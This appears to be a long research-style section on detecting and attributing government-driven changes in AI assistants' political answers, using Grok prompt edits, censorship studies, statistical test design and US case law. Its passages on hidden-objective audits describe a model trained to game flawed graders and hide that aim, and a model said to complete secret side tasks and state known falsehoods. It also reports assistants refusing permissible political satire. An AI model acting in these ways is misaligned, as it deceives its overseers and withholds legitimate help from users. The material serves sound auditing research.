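| Agent actions | Minutes to days (E) | 2–20 (E) | Failed tasks, often unexplained (D) | Tool permissions, action logs (E) | One tool, task or recipient (E) |

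The staff numbers are the least certain entries. An assessor should replace them with the provider's own list of who can make and approve each change. If officials set a short deadline, the provider will probably use the system prompt, a filter or an access rule, so the dated records for those three are the best place to start.

### How a few words changed Grok

Grok provides the best public record of what a small change to the instructions can do. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes several incidents from that year.

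In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and looked at its reasoning. They found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said that an employee had added it without Musk's involvement and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. SpaceDaily reports that it told one user its creators had instructed it to. An assistant's account of its own instructions is unreliable, but xAI then confirmed that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted this person had got around its review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten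 its reviews and monitor the assistant around the clock.

In early July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and days later Grok was praising Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a code update late on 7 July had restored outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours. By experimenting with the instructions, xAI's engineers traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one telling Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering. The prompt xAI published may therefore not have contained all the instructions Grok was following.

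Because the prompt was public by then, outsiders could date the later edits. Neumann and colleagues found that xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July. On 15 July, xAI told Grok to rely on its own analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

To measure the effect of such edits, *The New York Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under the prompts xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved more than half the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left (FlowingData, 2025). A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). The test suggests that the prompt alone can cause much of the shift, which Brookings had suspected came from fine-tuning. It also suggests that a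 prompt is an imprecise tool, since so many answers moved in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted.

These incidents show a provider's control over its assistant, but not government pressure. The February instruction protected a sitting president, but there is no public evidence that an official asked for it or any of the other changes.

Users noticed these changes because the answers were bizarre or offensive, or because Grok revealed the instruction. A later change was much less obvious. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) asked assistants to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics and migration from 0 to 100. In late October 2025, the web version of Grok gave scores from 10 to 92. Two weeks later it gave scores from 70 to 75, with no announced change of version. Scores through Grok's API stayed at about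 25.

Musk had meanwhile reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation of it. They could identify the change only because they had tested Grok beforehand. The study covers a single claim, so it can't show how far the change extended.

### Whether alignment methods help censors

In their 2026 position paper, Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods, which are meant to make AI systems behave as people intend, are also becoming tools for censorship. The training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre, and whoever defines "harmful" decides which topics are blocked. Better methods make the problem worse because they can remove a single subject and leave the rest of the assistant useful, whereas a crude filter blocks so much that users complain.

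Ball and Hackemann point to China's required refusals and to Grok as evidence that people already use alignment methods to control what assistants say. They also worry that a provider might apply the strictest government's rules to everyone, because separate versions cost more. They want alignment research to continue, since unaligned assistants have done serious harm. They also want independent audits, better tests for censorship and enough competing models that no single company or state controls the answers.

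One reply is that a provider can use the same methods to train a model to refuse improper orders. Under Claude's constitution, as quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Some evidence suggests that trained refusals work. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent eight models 322 requests for help that would violate the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of them.

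Refusals like these protect people against an official who types an improper request. They protect much less against an official who presses the provider, because the provider can train the refusals out of the model. Anthropic wants to keep that ability, for good safety reasons. Under its rules, reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), Claude should not undermine the ability of "legitimate principals" to retrain it or shut it down. If a court ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude, the company would presumably count as a legitimate principal. An article in Lawfare makes the broader point that the corporation that builds and configures the model holds the power.

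Trained refusals can help a censor directly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust or illegitimate rules. Such rules could include a ban on the dockers' strike.

The second reply is that written rules make an assistant's behaviour easier to inspect. OpenAI argues that they let people tell whether an odd answer is a mistake or a choice. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. For an assessor, this second reply is the better argument. If a company has published a rule against political slant, it must either change the rule in public or break it to meet a government's demand for slanted answers, and an auditor can look for both. The published rules may be incomplete, however, and OpenAI acknowledges that its public version may leave out some details.

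Ball and Hackemann are right that the methods work for whoever controls them. But giving up the methods would not remove a government's leverage, because the government could still demand a crude word filter or ban the assistant. It matters more who can change the rules and whether anyone outside the company would find out.

### When the public can't reach the version that matters

Results from testing the public assistant apply to other versions only if they share its weights, instructions and filters. In February 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was helping to fine-tune a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates.

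That version may restrict some content, and one person who worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The global ChatGPT would remain available in the country. A researcher could therefore test ChatGPT in Dubai and find nothing unusual, even if the version Emirati officials use is restricted.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that local versions of its consumer products may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. OpenAI also promises that if the law requires it to leave something out, the assistant will state in each response what type of information is missing and why, so a tester can look for those notices. These promises cover products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so they may not apply to a version built for a government's own staff.

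Versions can also differ for ordinary reasons. As of September 2026, this is easy to miss because a customer may see only the name "ChatGPT". According to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, GPT-5.2 was the only model available under OpenAI's option to run its models inside the UAE, even though the newer GPT-5.6 family was on sale elsewhere. A tester who compared the two could mistake the older model's behavior for censorship.

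Models with the same name can answer differently on the web and through the API. In February 2026, Scarso and colleagues got an average score of 75 from Grok 4.1 Fast through the API, while the web version returned zero in 13 of 15 attempts. A few months earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 attempts on the web but gave it 25 every time through the API. Researchers usually test the API because they can automate it, while most people use the website or app.

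Two people using the same version may also get different answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok's answers about guns varied with the user's stated views on abortion. Grok's answers about abortion changed between the releases tested in February and July, and outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had intended the change.

An assessor should ask the provider to list every version it runs. The list should show which weights, system prompt, filters and search settings each version uses, and which customers can use it. The assessor also needs permission to test the restricted versions. If the provider refuses, the assessor should record those versions as untested, however well the public one performs.

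## Testing whether an assistant's answers have changed

Once an assessor knows which versions of an assistant a provider runs, they can test whether its answers have changed. Most assistants choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question, so a few striking screenshots can't establish a change. The assessor needs enough answers, collected in the same way before and after the suspected pressure, to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation.

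### Designing the test

Suppose a senior official attacks an assistant for its answers about the president, and a month later users think the answers have become more favorable. Ideally, the assessor will have written the test questions before the attack. At a minimum, the assessor must write them before reading any new answers, because someone who chooses questions afterwards can easily end up with ones on which the answers happen to differ.

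*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared Chinese and American models using 145 questions about Chinese politics. Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, so they couldn't have chosen them to make the DeepSeek model they tested in 2025 look bad.

The questions should come in pairs that are identical except for one feature, such as the leader named. If the assistant has become kinder to everyone, the gap between its answers about the president and his predecessor will stay about the same. If it has become kinder only to the president, the gap will change.

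Asking for different kinds of work also helps. Some providers train their assistants to avoid giving political opinions, so a slant may be easier to see in a protest leaflet, a joke or a summary of a scandal. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then judged how positive each description was. The results varied with the model's region of origin and the language of the question.

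The assessor should ask each question in a new conversation and spread the work over several days, in case the provider is testing two versions at once. For each answer, the assessor should record the date, model version, language, country, account type and whether the answer came from the website, the app or the API. The assessor should also note whether web search, memory and extended reasoning were on.

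If testers don't record details such as the language of a question, they can see a change that never happened. Tang reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that China is not generally considered one. In Chinese, it answered that this depends on how you define democracy. Two testers who used different languages a month apart could mistake that difference for the effect of government pressure.

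Graders shouldn't know which answers came first. The assessor can mix the old and new answers, remove dates and version names, and replace the leaders' names with neutral labels where the text would still make sense. Two people should independently grade the same sample to show how often they disagree.

The assessor should also put the same questions to rival assistants on the same days. If the president has just ended a war, every assistant that searches the web may describe him more favourably. A rival under the same political pressure is a poor comparison, though, so the assessor should also run an open-weight model with fixed settings and no web search. That model can't change between the two tests, so if its scores move by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the grading.

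### How many answers a test needs

Suppose half of an assistant's answers about the president were favourable before the event, and the assessor wants to be able to detect a fall to 45 percent. The number of independent answers needed from each version is

*n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

where *p₁* is the old share (0.50), *p₂* is the new share (0.45) and *p* is their average (0.475). The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, which means that if nothing had changed, the test would wrongly report a change one time in twenty. The 0.842 sets the power at 80 percent, which means that the test would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. The result is about 1,565 answers from each version.

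Smaller changes take many more answers to detect. Reliably detecting a fall from 50 to 40 percent takes about 390 answers per version. With 100 answers per version, an assessor can reliably detect only a fall of about 20 points, so a small test that finds no change is weak evidence that nothing changed.

Testing many topics further increases the number of answers needed. If an assessor tests 20 unrelated topics at the 5 percent level and nothing has changed, there is still a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25 percent. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 3.02, and each topic needs about 2,980 answers per version. For 20 topics and two versions, that is about 119,000 answers.

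These figures assume that every answer is independent, but 20 answers to one prompt usually resemble each other. Statisticians measure the resemblance with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if repeated answers are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* answers per prompt, the total needed rises by a factor of

*1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

With 20 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt, the number of answers needed grows by a factor of 10.5. The assessor then needs about 16,400 answers per version, from roughly 820 prompts, instead of 1,565 answers to 1,565 different prompts. At that correlation, repeating a prompt never provides more information than two independent answers would, however many times the assessor repeats it. Writing new prompts is therefore usually a better use of effort than repeating old ones.

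The factor of 10.5 is cautious if both versions get the same prompts, because some of the differences between prompts then cancel out. A small trial run can show how much they cancel. Comparing the change with a rival's requires each set of answers to be about twice as large, because the rival's answers vary too.

A complete reversal is much easier to detect. If an assistant wrote a particular leaflet in all 20 attempts before the event and refused in all 20 afterwards, the change is clear without a statistical test, at least for that leaflet.

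### Three tests for censorship

The Oversight Board study of political criticism used matched requests. In March 2026 the board put seven requests to ten models from six companies. The requests concerned ten countries, five of which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. For each country the board named four targets, such as the president or the government in general, and it repeated every request five times. Technical failures left it with 13,524 answers.

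Two of the requests were for a critical protest flyer and a satirical poem. On average, the models refused these 14 percent of the time for the five freer countries and 34 percent for the five restrictive ones. Refusal rates differed widely between models, as the board's figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals, freer countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
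| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from about 200 answers to 40 prompts. That sample is large enough to detect a gap of 30 points but far too small to tell whether GPT-5.2's gap of one point is real.

The board built automatic graders using 1,090 answers that people had labelled. It then tested the graders on 390 new answers, each of which two reviewers had labelled without seeing the graders' results. The graders' labels matched the reviewers' 97 percent of the time.

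The board tested the models in English through cloud services, with the services' extra filters off, so the results may not match what people see in an app. The cause of the refusals is unknown, and the models' own explanations are little help. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president on the grounds that it couldn't do this for any political figure, yet it wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump. Nor can the models have simply absorbed each country's speech laws, because Taiwan protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten.

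Pan and Xu's study, published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, comes closer to testing the effect of a law. They compared four Chinese models with five American ones and aimed to ask each model 145 questions in 100 conversations, changing the order every time. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent.

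Some of the answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were within the American models' range.

Pan and Xu tested two innocent explanations for the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models. If the gap came only from censored Chinese text in the training data, models should refuse much more in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. If the gap came from Chinese companies having weaker technology or different customers, their models should also do badly on the 30 less sensitive questions, but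 the gap was much smaller on those questions.

Those comparisons make China's content rules a likely cause, but they don't show that any company received a specific order. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. That fits the explanation, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also account for its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their study doesn't establish a causal link. They tested the models through APIs, and in manual tests they found that consumer versions could also delete whole conversations. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact refusal rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

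The third study tested for censorship that a count of refusals would miss. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the two. It returned an error message or a blank for only 12 topics. For another 72, about 11 percent, the reasoning addressed the topic but the answer contained none of its key words.

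The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, to see what answer V3 would produce from it. On specific events, words such as "transparency" and "oversight" appeared less often in R1's actual answers than in V3's. This suggests that something removed material between R1's reasoning and its answer, though the study doesn't show whether fine-tuning or a separate filter was responsible. V3 comes from the same company and may leave out some of the same facts, which the comparison would miss.

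The study's weak point is its comparison group, which had only 20 topics, none of them about China. Qiu and colleagues found no suppressed answers in that group, but even if DeepSeek suppressed harmless topics as often as sensitive ones, about 13 percent of the time, there would be a 6 percent chance of finding none in 20. But a second measure, how many key words carried over from the reasoning to the answer, showed a statistically significant difference. A larger set of harmless topics about China would have been a better comparison.

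The two studies that tested DeepSeek in Chinese in 2025 counted different things. Pan and Xu counted apologies and statements like "I cannot", and found refusals in about 36 percent of answers. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks, and found outright blocking in 1.9 percent. The two teams also asked different questions. An assessor who compared the two figures as "before" and "after" would report a large change that came entirely from the method.

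None of these studies tested the same assistant before and after a particular government demand. They are more useful as baselines, because later researchers can ask the same questions and compare the answers.

### Providers' tests of political bias

Some providers publish their own tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair making the same request from opposing political sides. An AI grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether both sides got equally good help. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

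Anthropic has released the questions and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company also says it is working with three outside groups on a wider review of how its models handle free expression.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded in ways that range from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI found about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in earlier ones, and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of it. That estimate is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so it is weak evidence about the answers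 a government would care about.

Both tests mainly concern American politics in English, and OpenAI's test leaves out web search. A model could do well on either and still be slanted in another language. The tests also focus on left and right, but a government may want a different kind of slant. For example, an assistant that gives liberals and conservatives equally good help with tax policy could still refuse to criticise the president.

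Comparing a provider's scores over time takes care. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3 percent, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. This comparison is fair because Anthropic tested both models for the same report. But Anthropic updates its tests regularly, and an older model's score can differ from one report to the next, so the November 2025 score of 94 percent is not a valid baseline. Most of the improvement came from two kinds of request, for funny stories with a political point and for attempts to persuade the user. A change in the answers to a few kinds of request can therefore move the overall score, but the overall score can also hide such a change.

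### Checking whether the model itself changed

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Many APIs offer a version that is supposed to stay fixed, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that users have no practical way to verify this. Researchers have developed several checks, which differ mainly in how much access they need.

The simplest test only requires asking the assistant questions. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes LLMmap, a method that distinguishes 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy using eight carefully chosen questions. It works well when a provider has replaced one model with another. Small changes to the same model are harder to detect, and the paper cites research that found that testing outputs alone does not reliably detect subtle substitutions.

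A more sensitive check uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, which can shift before the answers look different. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that simple statistics on these probabilities can detect many kinds of change. But only 23 percent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a test for users who see only the answers, meant to be cheap enough to run often.

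An assessor with a genuine copy of the weights can do better. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a service's answers with those of an authentic copy on the tester's own computer. The paper reports that this method detects harmful fine-tuning and swapped models more reliably than earlier methods with the same number of questions. The method also avoids obvious test patterns, so a dishonest provider can't easily spot the tester and answer with the original model. Outsiders can use it for open-weight models, but for Claude or ChatGPT they would need the provider's cooperation.

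None of these checks shows whether a change was political. The provider may have fixed a security problem or installed new hardware. The checks are most useful when run every day, so that the assessor knows when to repeat the political questions.

### Searching a model for hidden aims

Ordinary questions may also miss a model that misbehaves only with particular subjects or users. In a hidden-aim audit, investigators look for a purpose that somebody has trained into a model and that the model doesn't reveal.

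Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known trial of such an audit in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from flawed automatic graders, even where this made its answers worse, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only send questions through an API, did not.

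Later in 2025, Anthropic had an AI agent attempt the same puzzle. The agent found the aim in 13 percent of attempts, or 42 percent when another system combined the findings of many attempts. These results come from one deliberately planted aim, and the investigators knew they were looking for something, so the results are only a rough guide to how often an audit would find a real aim. Failing to find a hidden aim in an ordinary commercial model is much weaker evidence than finding one.

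Newer models may be harder to audit. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected, which it regards as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Mythos 5.1 is also more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that tell it to assert things it knows to be false, when it judges the harm to be low. Officials who wanted an assistant to repeat a convenient falsehood might therefore need only a hidden instruction, which an audit of the weights alone wouldn't reveal.

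### How a careful test can still mislead

Grading errors matter most when the change is small. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes an automatic grader that was 91 percent accurate at recognising censored text, and Pan and Xu's measure of accuracy agreed with human judgment 83 percent of the time. If a grader gets one answer in ten wrong in each direction, a real fall from 50 to 45 percent looks like a fall from 50 to 46, and the number of answers needed per version to detect it rises from 1,565 to about 2,450.

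Two graders can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only said that the issue was complex, while Claude graded such pairs as failures. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. If a provider responded to pressure by making its assistant vaguer about one party, whether the test detected the change could depend on the grader. AI graders change too, so an assessor should keep every old answer and grade it again alongside the new ones.

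A provider may also change a default setting between the two tests, for example by turning on web search or longer reasoning for everyone. This does change the answers users get, but the provider may not have altered how the assistant handles political topics. Repeating the test through the API with the old settings can help show whether the new default caused the difference.

Assessors should count refusals separately. Suppose an assistant gives 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable answers about the president, then starts refusing 20 of the requests that used to produce unfavourable ones. The favourable share of the remaining 80 answers is 62.5 percent, up from 50, although the assistant praises him no more often than before. Its new reluctance to criticise him matters, but an assessor who reported only the percentage would make it look like increased praise.

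A refusal isn't always a sign of bias. In the Oversight Board's study, the models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time for both groups of countries, which looks more like a general policy of staying out of politics. OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal to discuss politics as one of its five kinds of bias, while Anthropic reports refusals separately, so the same cautious assistant can look more biased on OpenAI's test than on Anthropic's.

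Personalisation can make an unchanged assistant look as if it has changed. An assistant that remembers a tester's earlier questions may adapt to the politics it infers from them, a problem that *LLMs are ideological chameleons* examines in Brazil. New accounts with memory turned off give the cleanest comparison. But a provider could also deliberately treat some users differently, so the assessor should run a second set of accounts with invented political histories and use the same histories in the earlier and later tests.

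The hardest problem to fix is the lack of a baseline. If nobody tested the assistant before the official's attack, the assessor can look for an older version still available through the API, or repeat the questions from a published study with the same settings and grading. Users' saved conversations are a poor substitute, because people mostly save answers that surprised them. A regulator or large customer that expects to need this evidence should start testing now and repeat the test every month, since it can't collect missed answers later.

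## Showing that a government caused the change

A good test can establish that an assistant's answers changed and roughly when, but not why. Showing that a particular government's pressure caused the change usually takes evidence from inside the provider or the government.

The central question is whether the provider would have made the same change without official pressure. Pressure may explain only part of a change. Google, for instance, might have withdrawn Gemma a month later even without Senator Blackburn's demand, in which case the demand would explain the date of the withdrawal but not the decision. An assessor should judge separately whether pressure affected the decision, its timing and how far the company went.

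### Ruling out other causes

Providers often change their assistants, mostly for reasons unrelated to governments. If an assistant starts to refuse satire about a president, direct government pressure is one possible explanation. The table lists six others, with evidence that would help distinguish each from direct pressure.

| Explanation | What fits it | What fits pressure better |
|---|---|---|
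| Safety tuning | A reported failure or bad test result came first, and satire about all leaders changed | Only satire about this president changed |
| Commercial caution | Customers complained, and sales or brand staff asked for the change | Staff who deal with the government asked for it after a call from an official |
| New training data | The change arrived with a new model and affected unrelated subjects too | The model stayed the same, and someone edited the system prompt or a filter |
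| A general law | Every provider covered by the law changed around the date it took effect | One provider changed, or did much more than the law requires |
| The owner's views | The owner had wanted the change for a long time | The owner had resisted it until an official got involved |
| Anticipatory compliance | Staff discussed what officials might do, but no official had contacted them | An official complained about the answers before the change |

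New training data is the easiest of these to check if the older model is still available. The assessor can run the old and new models with the same system prompt and filters. If their answers match, something other than training caused the change.

An owner's views are hard to separate from a government's when the owner works for it. Musk was a senior adviser to Trump in February 2025, when Grok was instructed to ignore sources that accused either man of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer denied that Musk had ordered this. Even if Musk had, a record of the order might not have shown whether he was acting as the company's owner or as a member of the administration.

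Anticipatory compliance, in which a company makes a change that no official asked for, is the hardest to rule out because outsiders can't distinguish it from a response to a private threat. In either case, they see the same answers change in the same week, to the benefit of the same politician. Only a record of the company's contacts with officials can show which happened. The government's power caused the change in both cases, since the company wouldn't otherwise have made it. But with anticipatory compliance, there is no official to hold responsible and no demand for a court to forbid.

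### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule is a way to combine several pieces of evidence. Before looking at the evidence, the assessor estimates the odds that government pressure caused the change. For each piece of evidence, the assessor then estimates how many times more likely that evidence would be if pressure was the cause than if it wasn't, and multiplies the odds by that number.

The numbers in this example are invented. An assessor starts with a 5 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that pressure caused the new refusals. The change came within days of an official's attack on the company, and the assessor judges this timing to be three times as likely if pressure was the cause as if it wasn't, so the odds are multiplied by 3. Rival companies that nobody had threatened didn't change, so the assessor multiplies the odds by 4. Then a former employee provides an internal memo in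 which a manager orders the change and cites the official's demand as the reason. For the memo, the assessor multiplies the odds by 50.

| Evidence | Factor | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The change came soon after the attack | 3 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Unthreatened rivals didn't change | 4 | 12 to 19 | 39% |
| An internal memo names the demand | 50 | 600 to 19 | 97% |

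An outsider can normally hope to find only the timing of the change and how it compares with what rival companies did. In this example, that evidence puts the probability of government pressure at 39 percent. That would not be enough in an American civil case, where the plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not.

The starting estimate matters a great deal when the assessor's only evidence is patterns in the answers. Someone who started at 1 percent would reach 11 percent after the first two pieces of evidence, while someone who started at 20 percent would reach 75 percent. Neither could prove the other wrong, because nobody knows what share of changes to assistants results from government pressure. After the memo, they would be at 86 and 99 percent, and their disagreement would hardly matter.

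The memo has a large factor because a manager would rarely write that an official demanded a change if no official had. A change to one assistant and not another is weaker evidence, because companies make such changes every week and some will follow an official's complaint by chance. A test with more questions makes the assessor surer that the answers changed, but any of the causes in the first table could still explain the change.

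Documents can be ambiguous too. In July 2021 a Facebook executive explained in an email why the company had removed claims that Covid-19 was man-made: "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". A House committee published the email two years later. This is about as direct as such evidence gets, but "and others" leaves open how much of the pressure came from the White House. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, wrote to the same committee that officials had repeatedly pressed his staff, but that the decisions were the company's own. The email is better evidence because it was written at the time. The letter was written three years later to a committee investigating the administration, when the company may have had new reasons to blame officials.

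Failing to find a memo is also evidence, against pressure, but the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly the assessor could search. Suppose an outsider would have a 25 percent chance of seeing such a memo if pressure was the cause, and a 0.5 percent chance if it wasn't. Finding one has a factor of 50, as before, but finding none lowers the probability that pressure was the cause only from 39 to about 32 percent. An auditor with full access to the company's records might have a 90 percent chance of finding such a memo if pressure was the cause, and a 1.8 percent chance if it wasn't. Finding one still has a factor of 50, but finding none would lower the probability from 39 to about 6 percent. A company that says it has never yielded to pressure can therefore do a lot to support that claim by opening its records.

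### When the factors can't be multiplied

Multiplying the factors is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once the assessor assumes a cause, one piece doesn't make another more likely. Three news stories that all rely on the same anonymous employee count as one piece of evidence. If each story has a factor of 5, their combined factor is also 5, and multiplying them would wrongly give 125.

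The timing and the comparison with rivals can also fail this condition. Suppose the company had long planned to release a new model in the week of the official's attack. The release would produce a change soon after the attack, and only at this company, whether or not anyone felt threatened. Once the assessor has counted the timing, the absence of change at rivals adds little. If the factor for that absence is 1.5 instead of 4, the first two pieces of evidence give a probability of 19 percent instead of 39.

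An assessor can reduce the problem by using evidence from separate sources. Different people keep the company's dated record of edits and the official's calendar, so both records would be misleading only if those people made the same mistake. In the United States, anyone can request the official's side of the correspondence under public-records laws, though agencies can withhold parts of it and often take months to reply.

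### When persuasion becomes coercion

American courts face the same problem of proof when someone claims that officials used a private company to suppress speech. Under the First Amendment, officials may argue with a company and criticise it, but they may not threaten it to make it suppress speech. Three Supreme Court cases set most of the rules.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered objectionable for young readers. The commission thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what he had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban a book or fine anyone, but the distributor stopped selling the listed books. Despite the commission's polite wording, the court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship.

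In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, of pressing insurers to drop it. According to the complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if the company stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that her alleged conduct, if proven, would be unconstitutional. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

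To decide whether an official coerced a company or only tried to persuade it, lower courts consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive. A senator who posts that an assistant is biased is probably only trying to persuade. A regulator who privately offers to drop an investigation if the assistant's answers improve is probably coercing the company, even if the regulator is polite.

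A plaintiff who wins on that principle may still not receive any money. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the damages claim, because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month after *Vullo*, two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The court ruled 6 to 3 that none of them had standing, the personal stake needed to sue. It required evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular subject, and that the platform had then suppressed a particular plaintiff's posts on that subject. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order against future pressure, they also had to show that they were likely to be harmed again.

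The plaintiffs had a record of more than 26,000 pages, but they lost because the platforms had started removing such posts before many of the government's contacts and had their own commercial reasons for caution. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought that one plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, had shown enough of a connection between White House pressure and Facebook's restrictions on her. The majority conceded that she had the best case of the group but found most of the links she drew weak.

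### Why users are worse placed to sue

A provider that receives a government threat has the letter or remembers the call, and it knows what it changed. It can also sue over a punishment even if it changed nothing, as Anthropic did.

After *Murthy*, a user who thinks officials made an assistant more favorable to the president would have to identify the official, the provider and the subject, and show that the provider changed its answers on that subject because of that official. The user would normally need the provider's internal records to do this, but a court may dismiss the case before ordering anyone to hand them over.

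An assistant user's injury is also harder to describe than that of a social media user, who can point to a deleted post. Someone who gets a slanted answer has lost only the chance to read a better one. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* claimed a right to hear what other people would have posted, but the court found this theory far too broad unless the listener has a specific connection to the speaker. With an assistant, it isn't clear who the silenced speaker would be. Answers also vary, so one user's bad answer proves very little.

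People other than the threatened company sometimes win. The publishers who sued in *Bantam Books* won even though the commission had threatened only the distributor, partly because the commission had put their books on a list. Attorney General Bondi's demands to Apple and Meta were also easy to trace, because she had publicly taken credit for the removals. A user would have the best chance of winning if an official publicly took credit for changing an assistant's answers.

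### Why the Pentagon punished Anthropic

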